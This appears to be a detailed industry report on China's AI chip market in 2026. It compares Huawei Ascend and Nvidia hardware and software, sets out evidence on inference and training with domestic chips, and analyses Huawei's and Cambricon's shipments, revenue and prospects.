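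The Commerce Ministry said that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it did not name any and also called for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a planned summit between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it was partly a bargaining position. If Beijing retaliated by refusing further Nvidia imports, the domestic share would rise, but Chinese AI developers would lose another source of training chips just as the rule cut their access to chips abroad.

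## Whether Chinese chips can do Nvidia's work

Chinese companies can supply most of the accelerators in a market without doing most of its computing, because chips differ in speed and none of them runs at full speed all the time. The useful work that a group of accelerators does each second is roughly:

useful work = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The rest is lost while the chip waits for memory, for results from other chips or for instructions. A count of cards leaves out both peak speed, which depends on the chip, and utilisation, which depends largely on networks and software.

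### The chips on paper

The speeds below are in trillions of operations a second for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and they increasingly use the two shorter formats for inference. A dash means that the chip doesn't support the format or that the figure is missing.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
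| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | – | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | – | 1,560 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 425 | 804 | 1,560 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | up to 1,800 W |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | up to 1,400 W |

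All of these figures are makers' claims about peak performance, not measurements of a chip running a model. Tom's Hardware reported the 910C's figures. The 950PR's figures are for the Atlas 350, the card Huawei sells it in, and the 950DT's come from Huawei's specifications for a server with eight of the chips. The 950DT's power figure is an eighth of the server's maximum, so it includes fans and other parts, while Nvidia's figures are for the chip alone. Cambricon and T-Head are missing because there are no comparable figures for their latest chips.

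Both 950 chips are weaker in these products than Huawei originally announced. The announcement listed 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for each chip and 144 GB of memory for the 950DT. At the lower speed, the 950PR's total processing performance (TPP) falls from 8,000 to about 6,240. In a market of 64 such cards and 36 H200s, that would cut the Chinese share of computing power from 47% to 41%.

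The 950DT is also slower than the older 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. But the 950 series handles shorter number formats directly, which helps mainly with inference.

Huawei advertises the Atlas 350 as 2.87 times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody can verify the comparison on 4-bit numbers, because the H20 doesn't support them. On 8-bit numbers, the Atlas 350 would be about 2.7 times as fast if its 950PR chip matches the speed of the 950DT, which has the same processor. That would make Huawei's claim roughly right, but Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20's processor.

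Against Nvidia's better chips, the result depends on the job. The 950DT has 43% of the H200's 16-bit speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the parameters in use again for every token, so bandwidth sets an upper limit:

maximum tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek's V4-Flash model uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, a single 950DT could generate at most about 310 tokens a second, compared with about 370 for an H200 and about 110 for a 950PR. These limits show why the 950DT is much closer to the H200 in generating text than in arithmetic. They don't predict the speed of real systems, which serve many users at once and spread a model over several chips.

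The 950DT's lower price also narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 still offers more than four times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, based on the 950DT's listed speed.

### How supernodes offset weaker chips

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator, so developers split them across many. Slow links between the chips leave them idle. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs, each of which can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others. The speed between racks is about a ninth of that.

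Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks through one fast network. Each chip can send 0.4 terabytes a second, less than half as much as an Nvidia chip, but it can reach five times as many others at that speed. Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as an Nvidia one at 16-bit operations, but the system has more than five times as many chips as an NVL72 with Nvidia's GB200s. In total, it performs 300,000 trillion of these operations a second, almost twice as many as the NVL72, according to SemiAnalysis. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

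This arrangement suits the models Chinese developers now build. Most are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. When the fast network connects more chips, each chip holds fewer experts and has more memory left for users' requests.

Slower chips also need less from the network. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) derives a condition for hiding the exchange of data between experts behind calculation, so that the chips never wait for it:

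computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

The limit applies to V4-Pro, DeepSeek's largest model. A 910C performs 800 trillion operations a second and can send 0.4 trillion bytes in the same time. That is 2,000 operations per byte, well within the limit. Huawei's slower links are therefore fast enough for this part of the work.

Measurements on a CloudMatrix 384 support this, but they also show that other communication takes up much of the chips' time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of V4-Pro on the system. Before the team's improvements, traffic between experts took only 7.6% of the chips' working time. Other communication, mostly to combine partial results and pass data between stages of the model, took another 44.6%, bringing the total to more than half.

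Supernodes use a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated that the CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as the Nvidia rack, or more than twice as much for the same amount of calculation. Huawei's eight-chip server with the newer 950DT can still draw 14.5 kilowatts, while Nvidia rates its eight-chip H200 server at about 10.2 kilowatts. At peak 16-bit speed, Huawei's server needs more than three times as much power for the same amount of calculation.

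The network is also expensive. Copper cables can connect chips within a rack, but Huawei needs optical links between racks, with a module at each end to convert electrical signals into light. A planned Huawei system with 4,096 chips would need about 48,000 ordinary optical modules, almost 12 per chip, so Huawei intends to use 5,500 larger optical units instead. Epoch AI notes that larger systems need more switches, take up more floor space and fail more often.

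Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, can link 8,192 chips and was due in the last quarter of 2026. If its chips are as fast as those in the eight-chip server, it will have the same peak 4-bit speed as about 950 B300s, or 13 Nvidia racks. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, it could draw about 15 megawatts.

Huawei can't give every pair of chips in such a large system a full-speed connection. The system has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but it doesn't think the results so far show that these systems make up for the weakness of the individual chips.

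### CUDA and CANN

AI developers usually write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that works with many kinds of chip. The code describes each step, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, in general terms. To run the step, a chip needs a specific program, called a kernel, which divides the work among the chip's circuits and moves data to them at the right time. Nvidia's CUDA provides libraries of fast ready-made kernels and tools for writing new ones. Other Nvidia software built around CUDA coordinates many GPUs.

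CANN does the same for Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of running models on Ascend, lists CANN's main parts: a runtime that controls the chip, a library of operations, a compiler and a communication library. An adapter translates PyTorch operations into CANN kernels, so a simple model may need few changes.

Moving a leading model to another chip is harder because its developers have usually written their own kernels. DeepSeek's V4 would have required hundreds of small standard operations, but the company replaced most of them with custom kernels that each combine several operations. Running V4 fast on another chip requires an equivalent of each custom kernel.

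A direct translation of a GPU kernel often runs badly on an Ascend chip. The chip has one unit for multiplying grids of numbers and another, the vector unit, for simpler calculations on rows of numbers. The Shenzhen team found that V4's large multiplications kept the first unit more than 90% busy. The kernels for sparse attention, a step that selects the relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the computing time. The vector unit was busy for less than 10% of that time, because the chip spent most of it finding and moving scattered data.

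Software for serving models to users creates a similar problem. Many companies use vLLM, an open-source program that handles requests from large numbers of users. The field study reports that the Ascend version replaces substantial parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, with support varying by release. Companies may have to wait for a missing feature or write it themselves.

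Nvidia's software also has problems with some new models. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, one of Nvidia's inference programs worked poorly with it, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the code. AMD's software also worked poorly for the first few days. TrendForce reported that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers supported V4 on the day of its release, whereas new models had usually taken months to be supported on chips from companies other than Nvidia. The Chinese chips may not have run V4 efficiently that day, but the usual delay had been a real disadvantage.

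#### What Huawei has changed

Huawei has made CANN more like CUDA and opened it to outside developers. Wccftech named CANN Next, a version that imitates CUDA, as one reason the 950PR attracted more interest from Chinese buyers than earlier Ascend chips. The 950 series also supports GPU-style programming, in which a developer writes instructions for one small task and the chip runs thousands of copies. On the 910C, developers had to arrange work in long rows.

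Huawei said in September 2026 that CANN had moved to community-driven open-source development, according to Tao and Chi. Developers outside Huawei can now inspect the code, fix bugs and add missing kernels without waiting for Huawei's engineers. That should help most with unusual models, which a supplier can't anticipate.

The clearest gain for other developers since then has come from DeepSeek. In its June paper, the company said it had used both Nvidia and Huawei chips to test its method for exchanging data between a model's experts, but it released only the CUDA code. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run a model for customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, wrote that adapting such software independently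 had previously involved high barriers and slow returns for the Ascend ecosystem. DeepSeek might have released the code even if Huawei had kept CANN closed, so the opening's contribution is hard to determine.

AI could further reduce the work of moving off CUDA. The Shenzhen team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that writes and tunes Ascend kernels, and used it on V4's slowest operations. If such agents become reliable, a small company could adapt a model with few specialists, and Nvidia's large stock of existing code would be less of an advantage. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

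### Inference

The best evidence that Chinese chips can do demanding inference comes from DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek runs V4.1 Flash for large numbers of users on Huawei's 950DT, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources Ascend inference code") reported its operating results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Average length of input | 98,440 tokens |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds |
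| Output speed for one user | 137.9 tokens a second |
| New input processed per card at full load | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Input processed per card, including stored results | 929,600 tokens a second |
| Share of input for which the system had stored results | 97.2% |
| Revenue per card at off-peak prices | about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour |

An output of 138 tokens a second is much faster than a person can read. The wait for the first token is impressively short for such long inputs, but this depends heavily on reusing stored calculations when a user continues a conversation or an AI agent returns to the same files. With this reuse, the system processes only 2.8% of the average input, or about 2,800 tokens. A service that handled mostly new documents would be much slower.

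The stored results also explain the figure of 929,600 tokens a second. If the card processes 26,030 new tokens a second and these are 2.8% of the input, the total is 26,030 ÷ 0.028, or about 929,600. The 26,030 figure is the better measure of the chip because it leaves out tokens whose results were already stored.

These measurements come from live use, so they are better evidence than a specification sheet. But DeepSeek made them itself, and it supports the move to domestic chips. Independent tests of the same model on an H200 and a 950DT would be much stronger evidence.

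DeepSeek's earlier figures allow a rough comparison with GPUs. DeepSeek released the general version of its inference software, DeepInfer, in October. It put revenue at $38 per GPU-hour at the time, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026) ("DeepSeek has opened the source code of DeepInfer"). The Ascend card earned 46% as much. The two figures may involve different models and mixes of requests, and the type of GPU is unclear, so the ratio isn't a direct comparison of the chips.

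The Ascend figure shows that inference on Chinese chips can make commercial sense. A $20,000 card that brings in $17.60 an hour would recover its purchase price in about 47 days of continuous full use. That excludes electricity, the rest of the server, staff and idle hours, but there would still be room for profit if costs were several times higher.

Earlier results were weaker. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reported that DeepSeek found the 910C had 60% of an H100's inference performance. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about 80% of the H100's, so its relative performance was about a quarter lower in practice than on paper, probably because of software. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) measured 6,688 input tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek's R1 model. V4.1 Flash processes almost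 four times as many on a 950DT, but much of the improvement may come from the model, because V4 needs far less computation for long texts than its predecessors.

A shortage of chips limited V4's use on Huawei hardware at first. Huawei said on the day of the April release that its whole range of supernodes could run V4 for inference, the South China Morning Post reported. But DeepSeek warned that the service might have limited capacity until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship its 950PR supernodes in quantity, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

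DeepSeek also has unusually skilled engineers, and a bank or hospital with a few servers can't repeat their work. Ordinary users benefit only when the improvements reach standard software. A Huawei engineer said at a MiniMax event in December that the company had contributed a plug-in system to vLLM that lets different chips connect to it, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The same article reports that FlagOS, an open-source system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips and can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

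### Training

DIGITIMES reported in a July 2026 headline that Nvidia "still rules frontier training" in China, although domestic chips had taken more than half of the market. Training demands more of chips than inference does, partly because one failed chip can stop a run that uses thousands. Pre-training, the first stage, builds the basic model from trillions of tokens and usually takes most of the computing. Post-training then improves the model's behaviour or its skill in a particular field.

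Chinese developers have reported using domestic chips for some or all of these stages:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Chinese chips used | Work done on them |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascend chips | All training |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | 50,000 cards | All training |
| Xing4.0-29B (2026) | China Telecom | 29 billion | Ascend chips | All training |
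| Xing4.1-Preview (December 2026) | China Telecom | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | All training |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | – | Domestic chips | Pre-training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | DeepSeek | 284 billion | Huawei chips | An unknown part of training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted version (2026) | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | 1.6 trillion | Ascend 910Cs | Post-training only |

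LongCat-2.0 is the strongest counterexample to the DIGITIMES headline because Chinese chips had already been used to train this very large, competitive model. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released it more than three weeks before the headline appeared. It has as many parameters as DeepSeek's flagship, and Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, called it the largest Chinese model trained on domestic chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reported that it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in some programming tests.

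#### Difficulties in the developers' papers

China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how the 910C's weaknesses influenced the model's design. The chip is strong at large multiplications, but its vector unit and memory bandwidth are more limited. A model with many thin layers spends more time on steps that depend on them, so the team compared a 60-layer design with a 45-layer one with larger experts. The 45-layer version trained about 10% faster at a similar total size.

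The team also changed how it divided the model among chips, which raised training speed by 14.5% in a test on 1,024 chips. It had to reserve parts of the servers' ordinary processors because delays there could leave the accelerators idle. Chi and Xu reported that in late November China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days. The livestream is some public evidence that a run of this size took place.

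Huawei's own *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that training reached 30% of the chips' peak speed. Huawei used simulation to choose the model's dimensions without expensive trials on the hardware, and reduced the time and memory needed for communication between chips. It says the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

The Shenzhen team began with much lower utilisation. With publicly available software settings, V4-Pro used only 11.67% of its Ascend chips' peak speed. Better division of the work, closer coordination with the servers' ordinary processors and faster kernels almost tripled this to 34.22%. A 910C with a peak speed of 800 trillion operations a second would deliver about 93 trillion useful ones at the lower rate and 274 trillion at the higher one. An H200 would match the higher figure at only 28% utilisation.

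This was post-training on a fairly small scale. In June, James (2026) reported on what appears to be the same project in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, when the Shenzhen government said the project had used 1,000 chips. The work shows that the 910C can handle all the parameters of a very large model, but not that 1,000 of these chips could have trained it from scratch.

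The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei later said that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cited Reuters. Quartz (2026) noted that how the work was divided between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown, but the Financial Times's Chinese site reported that Nvidia's did most of it.

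#### Whether Nvidia still rules

A rough calculation suggests that the 910C's speed isn't what prevents Chinese developers from training a model like V4-Pro on it. Pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

China Telecom's 8,192 chips have a combined peak speed of about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The run would take them about 50 days at 34.22% utilisation and almost five months at 11.67%. A real run would take longer, because these estimates leave out failures, restarts and some of the work of handling long texts. But many Chinese companies could afford a cluster of this size, and whether the run took two months or five would depend largely on the software.

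A leading developer needs chips for experiments, failed attempts and post-training as well as for the final training run. A company that spends months adapting its software to domestic chips falls behind its competitors, and using Nvidia chips reduces both the time spent and the risk of falling behind. Epoch AI observes that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Some also rent Nvidia chips abroad for training.

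The headline is therefore right about what most of China's leading developers preferred in 2026, but wrong if it means that Chinese chips can't train large models. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. Meituan's and China Telecom's results have since made that look too pessimistic, at least for companies that can assemble thousands of chips and adapt their models to them.

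It is less clear how far beyond V4-Pro's size domestic chips can go. Xiang Ligang, the telecommunications analyst, told Global Times that training the largest models still required advanced hardware. Larger runs need more chips, with more communication between them and more failures, so the weakness of individual chips matters more as models grow. The number of chips available is also a limit. Chi and Xu reported that in December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said a lack of computing power had been the biggest constraint.

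### What this means for the market

Inference has become the main source of demand for AI chips in China, according to the November article on 中金在线. It is also what Chinese chips do best, so domestic suppliers could take most of the market even if every leading developer kept training on Nvidia hardware. The quality of the models running on Chinese chips would then still depend on Nvidia's chips, despite their minority share of the market.

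Beijing seems to accept this division, since the H200 quota reported in July was for training. A small number of imported training chips would hardly affect the domestic share of cards, but losing them could delay the next generation of Chinese models.

The line between training and inference is also becoming less distinct. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of post-training, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Producing the answers is inference. China Telecom already generates answers on one group of chips and updates the model on another. A developer with few Nvidia chips could do the same, reserving them for the updates and using Ascend chips for the rest. Domestic chips could therefore take over much of the training work before they replace Nvidia in pre-training.

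## Which Chinese companies gain

In his August article, Shilov named Huawei and Cambricon as the likely main winners from the shift to domestic chips. He credited DIGITIMES for the choice, but its April forecast put Cambricon far behind Huawei, in a group with T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon. Whether Cambricon belongs beside Huawei depends on whether winners are judged by number of cards, growth rate, profit or share price.

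### Huawei

DIGITIMES expected Huawei to take more than half of the 2.123 million high-end accelerators that Chinese companies would ship in 2026, or at least 1.06 million. Huawei is on course to ship about 1.14 million cards by IDC's count, so the forecast looks about right. The comparison is rough because IDC also counts Huawei's cheaper cards.

Two technology websites go further, with forecasts that Huawei will hold about 60% of China's AI chip market in 2026 (Mujtaba, *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*; Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). That share can't be right for all accelerators if IDC's growth forecast holds, because 60% of the market would be about 2.9 million cards, two and a half times the 1.14 million Huawei is on course to ship. It is possible for high-end accelerators alone. If Chinese companies sell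 between 1.65 million and 2.123 million of these and hold 90% of the high-end market, Huawei's share would be 48% to 62%.

Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The company based this forecast on existing orders for its 950PR chip. Morgan Stanley estimated all Chinese suppliers' sales for the year at about $21 billion, so Huawei would take 57% of them. Huawei's shipments are on course to grow by only 41%, so its revenue per card would rise from about $9,200 to $10,500. Huawei made the forecast in the spring, before Reuters reported that the company had raised prices, so it could earn more than $12 billion if it delivers the cards.

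#### Huawei's claim to have passed Nvidia

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claimed in an interview on 17 September 2026 that Huawei's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in share of the Chinese market. Chinese media published the interview in early October, in versions that differ in how sure he sounds. In 东方财富网's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达 中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026) ("Huawei's Xu Zhijun: Ascend's share of the Chinese market has passed Nvidia's; chip self-reliance is the inevitable path"), he says that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei can collect. 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Xu Zhijun: Huawei Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's") leaves out the "should". Both headlines present the claim as fact.

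In IDC's count, which ends in June, Nvidia was still slightly ahead of Huawei, but its shipments had fallen 31% from the previous half-year. If they fell by 31% again, Nvidia would ship about 470,000 cards in the second half, about 100,000 fewer than Huawei would at its first-half rate. Xu could therefore be right about the months before he spoke. On the same assumptions, each company would ship about 1.15 million cards over the whole of 2026.

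Huawei was probably already well ahead of Nvidia in high-end chips. TrendForce's 90% forecast can be right only if Nvidia shipped fewer than about 150,000 high-end cards in the first half, roughly a quarter of Huawei's total. Xu didn't say which products he was comparing.

#### Supply and new products

Xu said Huawei's sales depended on how much it could produce, and it could not meet demand even within China. It therefore puts Chinese customers first and sells only very small quantities abroad. He expected the world's supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's somewhat later. His claim of a shortage is credible because Huawei loses sales by turning away foreign customers, although suppliers have reason to describe their products as scarce.

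Much of Huawei's output goes into very large systems. 芯智讯 reports that the company has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes with 384 of its 910C chips each, or at least 384,000 chips in total. That equals more than a quarter of the cards IDC counted for Huawei between January 2025 and June 2026. Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, equal to more than a fifth of its likely 2026 shipments.

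Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, expects China to have six or seven leading AI developers within two years, each training models that need a cluster of about this size. Six such clusters would take over 1.5 million cards, which is more than Huawei can make in a year at its current rate.

Huawei's prospects for 2027 depend on the 950DT, its training chip. Xu expected large-scale deliveries of supernodes with this chip to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The company plans to follow it with the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT would launch almost as soon as large-scale deliveries of the 950DT began, so one of the two may well be delayed.

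### Cambricon's accounts

TrendForce reported that Cambricon's revenue rose 108% in the first half of 2026 to 5.996 billion yuan (about $890 million), and its net profit rose 123% to 2.311 billion yuan. Cambricon's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) ("Third-quarter report for 2026") shows revenue of 9.526 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 107%, and net profit of 3.715 billion yuan, up 131%.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue (yuan) | Change from previous quarter | Net profit (yuan) | Change from previous quarter |
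|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2.89 billion | about +50% | 1.01 billion | about +120% |
| Second | 3.11 billion | +8% | 1.30 billion | +28% |
| Third | 3.53 billion | +13% | 1.40 billion | +8% |

Cambricon's revenue grew faster in the third quarter than in the second. FintecDaily's *存货82亿、现金流降66%，寒武纪在赌产能* (2026) ("Inventory of 8.2 billion, cash flow down 66%: Cambricon is betting on capacity") described growth as slowing with every quarter, which is true of profit but not of revenue.

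Cambricon had never made an annual profit before 2025, but it kept about 40% of its third-quarter revenue as net profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was near 55% in the first half (Li, 2026, *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*). Its accounts list 123 million yuan of one-off government subsidies in the first nine months, about 3% of net profit, so subsidies don't explain the result.

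Very little of Cambricon's profit has turned into cash. Its operations brought in 228 million yuan over the nine months, 6% of its net profit, and in the third quarter they used more cash than they generated. Most of the difference went into parts and unfinished products. Inventory grew from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion at the end of September, and advance payments to suppliers quadrupled to 3.0 billion. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) ("Leading domestic AI chip company: profit up 147%, inventory above 10 billion yuan") concluded that Cambricon was locking in production capacity at its suppliers on a large scale.

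Cambricon's inventory is very large for its size. At a gross margin of 55%, the company spends 45 yuan on products that it sells for 100, so 11.7 billion yuan of inventory could support about 26 billion yuan of sales, or almost two years' worth at the third-quarter rate. Cambricon may be preparing for a new chip or protecting itself against rising prices. It may also have plenty of one component while it waits for another, since it can't finish a card without both a processor and memory. If a new chip made the current one obsolete, the inventory would lose much of its value.

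#### One large customer

*Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026) reports that five customers provided 94% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and one of them about 80%. Chinese media identify that customer as ByteDance. Cambricon hasn't disclosed whether its revenue has become less concentrated since then, though Peddie expects Alibaba to become a significant buyer.

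Cambricon's revenue per card was about 60,000 yuan in the first half. At that price, ByteDance's reported advance order for 200,000 chips would be worth about 12 billion yuan, more than Cambricon's total revenue for the first nine months. But at the end of September, all Cambricon's customers had paid only 141 million yuan for products not yet delivered. ByteDance has therefore paid little in advance and could probably reduce the order at little cost, while Cambricon has already spent billions on parts.

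ByteDance has also begun buying from smaller companies. *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) reports that ByteDance bought tens of thousands of processors at a favourable price from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai GPU designer, and was in talks with others. *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) puts the planned purchase at 50,000 or more inference chips, half as many cards as Cambricon shipped to all its customers in the first six months of the year.

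For now, the shortage limits how much Cambricon would lose if ByteDance left. If ByteDance cancelled some of its order, other buyers would probably take the cards. Cambricon will be more exposed once supply catches up with demand.

#### Targets for 2026 and beyond

Cambricon will almost certainly miss its reported 2026 target of 500,000 accelerators. If its revenue per card stayed at the first-half level, it shipped about 160,000 in the first nine months and would need to ship another 340,000 in the last three.

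A broker's forecast of 16.2 billion yuan in revenue for the year, which FintecDaily reported, also looks too high. It would require 6.7 billion yuan in the fourth quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter figure. If revenue instead grew by another 13% in the fourth quarter, the year's total would be about 13.5 billion yuan.

Peddie reports a target for Cambricon of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028. After revenue of 13.5 billion in 2026, the company would have to average about 43 billion in each of the next two years, more than three times as much. At current prices, that is roughly 720,000 cards a year. To reach the target, Cambricon would need several times as many wafers and memory chips as it gets now.

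### How a company with 5% of cards can be a top winner

In the first half of 2026, Cambricon had 5% of the Chinese market by IDC's count, behind T-Head's 7%. Cambricon's growth is a stronger reason than its market share to consider it a top winner. The table compares each supplier's shipments in that half-year with its half-year average for 2025.

| Supplier | Cards, average half-year of 2025 | Cards, January–June 2026 | Change |
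|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei | 406,000 | 572,000 | +41% |
| T-Head | 133,000 | 133,000 | none |
| Cambricon | 58,000 | about 100,000 | about +70% |
| Kunlunxin | 58,000 | about 80,000 | about +40% |
| Hygon | 42,000 | about 60,000 | about +45% |
| Other Chinese makers | 125,000 | about 345,000 | about +175% |

Cambricon grew fastest of the five companies, but it started from a small base. It added about 42,000 cards, a quarter of the 166,000 that Huawei added.

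The companies in the last row may have added even more than Huawei. Their total is uncertain because it is what remains after subtracting several estimates. But even if Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon had each shipped 100,000 cards, the upper limit Eastmoney gives, the companies in the last row would have shipped about 285,000, more than twice their 2025 rate.

Cambricon made more profit in the first nine months than any other listed Chinese company that specialises in AI chips. T-Head ships more chips than Cambricon but has no comparable profit figure, because Alibaba owns T-Head and uses many of the chips in its own data centres. Huawei's AI chip revenue is five to six times Cambricon's, but Huawei doesn't publish a separate profit figure for its Ascend chips.

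Most of the rise in Cambricon's share price came before TrendForce published its forecast. The company's market value passed 1 trillion yuan in late June, FintecDaily reported, but had fallen to 574 billion yuan by 27 October, according to Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*. Hygon's shares had also fallen more than 40% from their peak. Ge attributed both declines to a wider sell-off over doubts about the return on AI investment. Cambricon's shares fell even though the company's profit more than doubled.

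Both companies were still expensive in late October. Each was valued at about 115 times its annualised profit, even though Cambricon's profit was growing almost three times as fast as Hygon's. Investors may have expected Cambricon's growth to slow sooner or seen its dependence on ByteDance as a greater risk.

### Chips that internet companies design themselves

Internet companies can take sales from chip suppliers such as Cambricon by designing their own chips, but so far both groups are growing. Deng reported that in June TrendForce expected the internet companies' own chips to gain three percentage points of China's AI server market in 2026 and Chinese chip suppliers to gain ten. Nvidia and other foreign companies would lose that share.

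T-Head's shipments may be flat because of limited production capacity rather than weak demand, since it shares SMIC's crowded production lines with Cambricon. Its prospects improved in November, when the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. Leading Chinese model developers then indicated that they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to research by the brokerage Orient Securities, summarised in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026). T-Head would then compete directly for outside customers. The summary doesn't mention Cambricon.

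Kunlunxin has a similar position at Baidu. It was level with Cambricon in card shipments in 2025 but shipped slightly fewer in the first half of 2026.

ByteDance is Cambricon's largest customer, and its own chip is the greatest threat to Cambricon because a successful design could replace those purchases. But Samsung reportedly makes ByteDance's chips, and it suspended some shipments to China after the November rule on foreign foundries. If Samsung can't deliver, ByteDance will need more chips from Cambricon and other suppliers in 2027. ByteDance could also move its design to SMIC, but engineers would need time to adapt it to SMIC's process. After that, ByteDance would buy fewer of Cambricon's cards and compete with it for wafers.

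In the next year or two, internet companies are more likely to limit Cambricon's growth than to displace it. After that, Cambricon will have to offer something its customers can't design for themselves, such as better software or a lower cost per token.

### Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren

| Company | Period of 2026 | Revenue (yuan) | Growth from a year earlier | Net profit (yuan) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
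| Hygon | January–September | 14.96 billion | 58% | 2.85 billion |
| Cambricon | January–September | 9.53 billion | 107% | 3.71 billion |
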